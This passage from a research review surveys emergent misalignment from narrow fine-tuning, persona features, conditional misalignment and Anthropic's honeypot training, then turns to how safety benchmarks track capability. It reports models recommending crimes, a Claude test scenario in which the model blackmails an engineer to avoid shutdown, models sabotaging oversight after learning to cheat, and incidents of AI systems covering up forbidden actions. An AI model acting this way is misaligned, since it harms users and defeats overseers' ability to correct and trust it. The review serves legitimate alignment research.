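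Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

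The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training, so it isn't just a loss of that training. It also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer, not examples of bad answers. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Edward Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in much smaller models from several developers, including models with 14 billion weights that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and were 99% coherent. But rates from different studies are hard to compare. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different thresholds, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights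 on odd but harmless data. Training on unpopular tastes in art and design produced misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and training on toilet humour did so 4.5% of the time. A low rate after training on harmful data may therefore only reflect that the data was unusual.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder that split its activations into 2.1 million features. They measured which features became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers and selected the 1,000 most promising. They then steered the original model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token. Ten features stood out for producing misaligned answers while leaving the model mostly coherent.

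The strongest of the ten features was active on text in which morally questionable characters speak, and on jailbreaks that use role-play. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its initial training text, including malicious ones. On this account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, because this lowers the training loss, and the model then shows that character's other behaviour too.

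A simplified calculation shows how few examples it could take to shift a model towards a malicious character. Suppose a model acts as a careful assistant with probability 0.999 and as a malicious character with probability 0.001. The careful assistant writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and the malicious character does so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each insecure answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. Its probability rises to 4.8% after one example, 71% after two and 99% after three. If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both characters would supply it, so the odds hardly change, which matches the result of Betley's educational control.

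The calculation leaves out other characters who would fit the data equally well, such as a programmer who is careless but otherwise harmless. If this programmer also writes insecure code 50% of the time but starts out ten times as probable as the malicious character, the model ends up 91% careless and 9% malicious. Whether narrow training has broad effects therefore depends on which characters the model has already learned and how easily training can reach them. Gradient descent doesn't actually apply Bayes' rule, so the numbers only illustrate the argument.

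Later work supports the idea that the characters exist before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified its persona directions before creating any misaligned model and compared their effects with those of random directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly released models. Steering with a single feature could produce misalignment rates of up to 62% or return misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

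In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested whether models misaligned by different data use the same internal parts. They fine-tuned three copies of a model with three billion weights, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

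They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers and, for comparison, the average share for ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
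| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Transplanting the three shared heads from one copy to another restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. This is some of the most direct evidence for a common mechanism, but it comes from nine prompts and one small model. All three datasets consist of harmful advice, so the heads may be specific to that behaviour.

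### More than one kind of misalignment

Wang and colleagues found that models misbehaved in different ways depending on their training, whereas a single trait should produce roughly the same pattern however training brings it about. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, yet scored zero on the main misalignment test.

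Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuning eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measuring eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data and reported each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase. For example, if deception rises from 60% to 76% of answers, the change is 0.16/0.40, or 0.4.

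The misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions was a good measure of overall damage, with a correlation of 0.84 with the average change across the eight behaviours. It was worse at showing which behaviours had worsened. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on Betley's questions but still increased discrimination by 0.18.

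Susceptibility also varied between models, from an average change of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's figure may partly reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tests fell by almost seven points. Qwen's may reflect the fine-tuning method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

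Misalignment can also depend on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

The same pattern appeared when researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. Instructing it to write the answer inside a Python template raised the rate to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22.3%.

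Wang and colleagues had almost eliminated misalignment by fine-tuning an affected model on 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could return when prompts contained cues related to code, even after training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. They also found that even Betley's educational control data made GPT-4.1 misaligned if the test questions resembled the training prompts. They suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts.

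### Training a model to have good character

If a few thousand bad examples can spoil a model's behaviour in general, good examples might improve it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their main tests were "honeypots", fictional situations in which a model working towards a goal has an opportunity to do something seriously wrong. In one, Claude learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and can use this for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three types of honeypot.

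The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar honeypots in which the AI behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues compared this with training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations are much less like the test because the model itself never has to act.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
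| Honeypots, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, AI also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewriting | not given | 19% |

Training on honeypots improved the honeypot results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, though it was trained on far less data. This is good evidence that training on advice can improve behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data.

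The last row shows that the advice conversations had hardly any effect without the final step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it. But the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasons caused the effect.

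The group also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, without using demonstrations. None of these texts was written to resemble the honeypots. This training lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

They favour an explanation similar to Wang's. Claude's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in its initial training, much of it probably from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This also shows a weakness in the remedy, because a good character that depends on the model's name is itself a conditional persona.

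Kutasov and colleagues developed both the training and the tests at one company. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, gave a less favourable assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

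The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov's own honeypot training generalized poorly, and success with one carefully prepared dataset doesn't mean alignment training usually works that well. Lindsey offers a general judgement rather than a controlled comparison, but he is writing about models that had already benefited from the newer methods, which Anthropic had used in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

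Fixes for individual problems can also generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a new benchmark, in longer conversations and on larger models. Each method targeted one failure, so this success doesn't require a common trait behind the failures.

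### A shared trait or several habits

A few shared traits, each stronger in some contexts than others, explain the evidence so far better than one general trait does. Completely separate habits also explain it poorly, because training a model to give bad advice about cars would then not be expected to make it recommend bank robbery. Anthropic's own tests support, within limits, the claim that good character carries over to new situations, but there is no such support for the stronger claim that good character is enough to ensure good behaviour in all of them.

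Correlations across models can't show which of the two explanations is right, because more intensive fine-tuning could worsen every habit. Repairing a single behaviour would be more informative. Suppose fine-tuning has made a model deceptive, sycophantic and abusive, and further training removes the deception using examples that involve neither of the other two. Sycophancy and abuse should also decline if all three depend on one trait, but stay the same if they are separate habits. Wang's experiment with correct health advice came close to this test and gave a mixed result. Training on the advice removed nearly all the broad misalignment, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code.

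Steering could provide a similar test if researchers found a direction using one behaviour and then measured its effect on others. Wang and colleagues chose their features partly for their effect on a broad misalignment score, so the broad effects are less surprising. A direction found from bad medical advice alone would be stronger evidence for a shared trait if it also controlled discrimination or cheating on programming tasks. Both tests should include prompts with cues from the training data, since Dubiński's results show that a trait can seem gone when it is only inactive.

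A third possibility is that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in the voices of many characters as it did before. If the assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, a shift in the assistant's own character would be enough to explain the effect.

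## Why claims of this kind keep returning

The idea that one character trait governs a language model's behaviour appeared about thirty years after the idea that flat minima explain generalization. In both cases, researchers saw several faults get better or worse together and looked for one property that would explain them. There are several compatible explanations for why this keeps happening, some of which reflect better on the field than others.

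### Properties that are partly related

The most charitable explanation is that many of these properties are related. In the Laplace approximation, a flat minimum gives a wide posterior. Randomized smoothing gives any classifier a bounded Lipschitz constant. In the linear classifier, rotating the weight vector slightly without changing its length increased flatness, confidence and robustness at once. When someone starts from a simple model and finds that one property helps with two faults, the finding is often correct.

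The trouble comes from combining such results. Each has its own conditions, such as weights of fixed length or a perfect fit to the data, and a real network may meet one set of conditions but not another. Two positive correlations also don't always imply a third. If flatness had a correlation of 0.7 with smoothness in the input, and smoothness had a correlation of 0.7 with resistance to attack, the correlation between flatness and resistance to attack could be anything from −0.02 to 1. Two correlations of 0.9 would guarantee at least 0.62, but among the properties discussed so far, correlations that high have come mostly from toy networks.

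### One training choice, many measures

Two measures can also move together because a third factor changes both, which is called confounding. Neural networks are especially prone to it because nearly every training choice affects all the weights, and the weights determine everything else. Suppose the learning rate accounts for half the variation in both flatness and accuracy across a set of models, moves both in the same direction, and is the only connection between them. Their correlation is then 0.5, but making the models flatter by other means would not improve accuracy.

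Something like this seems to have happened repeatedly. Among the fine-tuned CLIP models, the learning rate affected both sharpness and how far the weights moved from a robust starting point. Stylized images raised shape bias but also served as strong data augmentation.

The confounding objection doesn't refute every claim, because some experiments have changed the proposed cause directly. Penalizing the direction of a network's gradients made it more robust, and transplanting three attention heads between misaligned models transferred much of their effect. Comparing only models trained in the same way can also hide a real effect, because the models may differ too little in the property.

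### General capability

For language models, the most important confounder is probably general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) correlate with it. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and rescaled each test to the same mean and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

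They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
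|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 | −0.32 |
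| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68, so the first three benchmarks behave much like extra capability tests. A change that only made a model more capable would probably raise its scores for moral knowledge, truthfulness and helpfulness. Researchers who made such a change could easily credit one new property with three safety improvements. If they had tested it on the last three benchmarks instead, it would probably have looked harmful.

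Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capability, and they use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. A benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether it tracks capability. For example, two tests of adversarial robustness in image classifiers gave opposite results. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy. Resistance to projected gradient descent attacks, measured on adversarially trained models, had a correlation of −0.42.

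A safety improvement can be real even when it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, users benefit, but the benefit comes from capability rather than the property the inventors had in mind. Some negative correlations result from how people define safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 simply because it can help design weapons.

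A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026), supports part of this account and complicates the rest. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others meant to measure the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so even among faults that concern refusal, models with less of one tended to have more of the other.

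They also found a confounder in the scoring. In a regression predicting how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlated, a shared answer format had a coefficient of 0.28 and a shared concept had 0.14. When they classified format only by whether another language model graded the benchmark, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53 and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation. A training method could therefore appear to fix several faults because it produces answers in a style that these graders score highly.

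Capability doesn't explain everything, however. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models working as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. They combined two tests of knowledge into a capability score and compared it with three kinds of behaviour. The score had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they expanded the comparison to about 40 models, the correlation was −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar.

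*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on such agents, reports that fine-tuning aimed at safety reduced their vulnerability by much more than general scaling would predict. Vulnerability therefore depends on developers' choices as well as capability, so real fixes are possible.

### Redefinition after a failure

Sharpness, disentanglement and shape bias all have several definitions, so a failed test rarely forces anyone to give up the claim. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) use a parody to show that a good fit can mean little. They rounded networks' weights and counted how many were prime. The count tracked test performance in both grokking and double descent, where test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger.

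Their "unified theory" therefore covers two famous puzzles, but it is useless because it describes results they had already seen and gives no reason to expect it to fit others. They compare such theories to the ad hoc hypotheses that the philosopher Karl Popper criticized, which people add only to reconcile a theory with a conflicting experiment.

The more definitions of sharpness researchers try, the more likely it is that one will seem to predict error by chance. If twelve useless measures each have an independent 5% chance of doing so, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. Real definitions of sharpness overlap, which lowers this figure, but researchers can also choose among datasets, architectures and training settings, which raises it.

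Changing a definition after a failed result is legitimate if there is another reason for the change and the new definition makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Adaptive sharpness meets both conditions. The older measures needed repair whatever the experiments found, because of Dinh's reparametrization objection, and the repaired measure could still fail, as it often did on modern networks. Responding to those failures by picking a different definition for each set of networks would make the claim impossible to disprove.

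Calibration gives another example of a justified choice. The Brier score, a common measure of the quality of a model's probabilities, averages the squared gap between those probabilities and the actual outcomes. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and a good Brier score across chat models answering questions from a broad knowledge test. For root mean square calibration error, which is closely related to expected calibration error, the correlation was only 0.20.

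A more accurate model can look better calibrated on the Brier score even when it isn't, because the score adds the squared calibration error to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an answer given with a particular confidence is right. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. This is a reason to prefer calibration error when comparing models' calibration, whichever claim that favours.

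Definitions can also get worse over time. Ren and colleagues note that early research on corrupted images used scores that corrected for a model's general accuracy, and that later work increasingly used scores without that correction.

### Weak first tests

Most of the claims first succeeded on small datasets, with few architectures, or against attacks that weren't designed to beat the defence. A small sample alone can produce a convincing pattern. Wang and colleagues' study of agents at first found a trade-off between two safety benchmarks. Models that were better at recognizing harmless behaviour seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

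A test can also be weak because a trivial strategy passes it. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks in that study, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

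The faulty attacks on Bayesian networks are a more serious case.

Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that starting with small experiments lets researchers with little computing power contribute, and that simple settings are easier to analyse mathematically. The problem is usually that the conclusion is much broader than the test. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) distinguishes reproducible results, where repeating an experiment gives similar numbers, from reproducible inferences, where different experiments support the same conclusion. Shared code makes results easier to check, but conclusions about which method is best often change with the experimental setting. Ordinary training could therefore match the specialized methods in DomainBed even if everyone had reported their numbers correctly.

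### Research practice

Habits of writing and reviewing help weak claims survive. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) write that papers often present speculation as explanation. Their main example is batch normalization, a method that rescales a network's activations during training. The 2015 paper that introduced it attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of hidden activations as training proceeds. The paper never specified how to measure this shift, and some later work suggests the explanation is wrong. Another paper nevertheless called it "well-known" that this shift makes deep networks hard to train.

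Researchers also often fail to identify which part of a method produced the gain. Lipton and Steinhardt cite Melis and colleagues, who found that the improvements reported for a series of new language-model architectures came from better tuning of the training settings. With equal tuning, the best results came from the LSTM, a design that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had published in 1997.

Vague words make it easier to extend a claim from one fault to another. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called words that have several meanings "suitcase words". Lipton and Steinhardt apply the term to "interpretability", and they note that "generalization" can mean success on new data of the same kind or success in the real world. "Robust" also has several meanings. A paper may show that a network withstands tiny changes to pixels, and a reader may assume that it can also handle foggy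 images.

Corrections can come slowly, as with the claim that Bayesian networks resist attack. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning conferences have no robust process for correcting flawed papers they accepted, and propose a dedicated track for refutations and critiques. Such a track would give researchers more reason to write them, although others can still cite a paper after it has been refuted.

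The reasons these habits persist are less certain. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect rapid growth, too few experienced reviewers, and rewards from the press and investors, but they label this as speculation and include their own papers among the bad examples. Ren and colleagues also point to public relations and grant applications. Their one concrete case is that Google DeepMind reported results on a set of bias questions as a safety measure, although the questions' creators had meant them only as a control. They don't measure how common such cases are. A paper offering one fix for five faults probably attracts more attention than a paper offering a fix for only one, but none of these works tests that directly.

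Stricter standards would also have drawbacks. The 2012 paper that made deep networks dominant in image recognition combined several techniques without testing each separately, and some later proved unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that waiting for those tests may not have been worthwhile. They also agree that high standards can hold back unusual ideas, but say that many of the checks they want take only a few extra days. That is too optimistic for some claims that one property would solve many problems, such as those about Bayesian posteriors, where a near-exact test takes an enormous amount of computation.

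### Why unification looks like explanation

Bad habits can't fully explain why these claims return, because the wish to explain many things by one is a respectable part of science. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked how explanations give people understanding. He rejected the answer that an explanation shows an event was to be expected, since a barometer lets people predict a storm without understanding it. He also rejected the answer that an explanation relates strange things to familiar ones, because people are familiar with radios and refrigerators without knowing how they work, and physics often explains ordinary things by much stranger ones.

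Friedman's own answer was unification. *Explanation = unification?* (Roche and Sober, 2017) summarizes his view as the claim that one law explains several others when it reduces the number of laws that people have to accept independently. His example was the kinetic theory of gases, which explains several separate gas laws by the motion of molecules. Philip Kitcher criticized the details of Friedman's account in 1976. Roche and Sober think a modified version can meet Kitcher's objection, but they raise a new one.

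In 1981 Kitcher offered a different version, in which a theory unifies by using the same pattern of argument repeatedly. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) describes the best explanation on this view as the one that covers the most phenomena. Kitcher thought the idea was already common. According to Shaffer (2020), he saw it as underlying the official doctrine of Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation Friedman had attacked.

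The argument for flat minima fits Kitcher's description well, because researchers applied the picture of a loss that shifts sideways first to new samples of data and then to new kinds of image. Each use makes the argument look more powerful but also repeats any mistake in the original picture.

Friedman's barometer also shows why a correct unifying explanation may not provide a fix. Low air pressure explains both the falling needle and the storm, but holding the needle still won't stop the rain. Flatness or a readable gradient might be like the needle. Unification alone doesn't establish that a property is a cause people can change. Bangu (2016), in *Scientific explanation and understanding*, reports that most philosophers of science now seem to favour causal accounts of explanation, although he defends unification.

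Philosophers also disagree about whether the unifying account suits neural networks. In a 2022 exchange, Yunus Prasetya argued that very complex networks may not allow unifying explanations, while Adrian Erasmus and Tyler Brunet replied that they do. Stein and Raidl (2026) give a reason for doubt in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Training depends on the starting weights and the data, and each step affects the next, so an explanation of one training run may not apply to another. This is consistent with the finding that the correlation between sharpness and error changed sign from one set of networks to the next.

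Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that networks can capture real regularities, but that their competence often consists of fragments that work locally, with little to unify them. If he is right, a property that improves one fragment may leave the others unchanged.

Another dispute is about using one architecture for every task. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) argues that the explanatory value of unification doesn't justify this, at least for now, because it is unclear what the shared architecture would explain. For example, good results with transformers on both text and images don't show that the brain works like a transformer.

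These doubts don't rule out general results about neural networks. The reparametrization objection applies to every ReLU network with more than one layer, and a Lipschitz certificate holds regardless of how the network was trained. But both are theorems with stated conditions, and neither is meant to fix several problems.

### The case for making such claims

A claim that one property will fix five problems makes five predictions, each of which could turn out to be false. This makes it more useful than a vague hope that better representations will lead to safer models. The strongest versions of such claims are also the easiest to refute. For example, a single network that had memorized its training data was enough to refute the strongest claim about flat minima.

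Failed claims have also led to useful methods, such as sharpness-aware minimization and the DomainBed tests. Jeffares and van der Schaar describe the same pattern for the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that would perform as well if trained alone. Researchers have not found a practical way to identify such networks before training, but the idea that a few weights matter most has influenced quantization and efficient fine-tuning.

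These benefits don't show that the effort was well spent, since nobody knows what the same researchers would otherwise have found. Given that uncertainty, Jeffares and van der Schaar ask researchers to favour explanations that make predictions beyond the setting that inspired them. They quote Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. He later said that he didn't think people should still be working on it, but that the original paper held lessons for how to do science.
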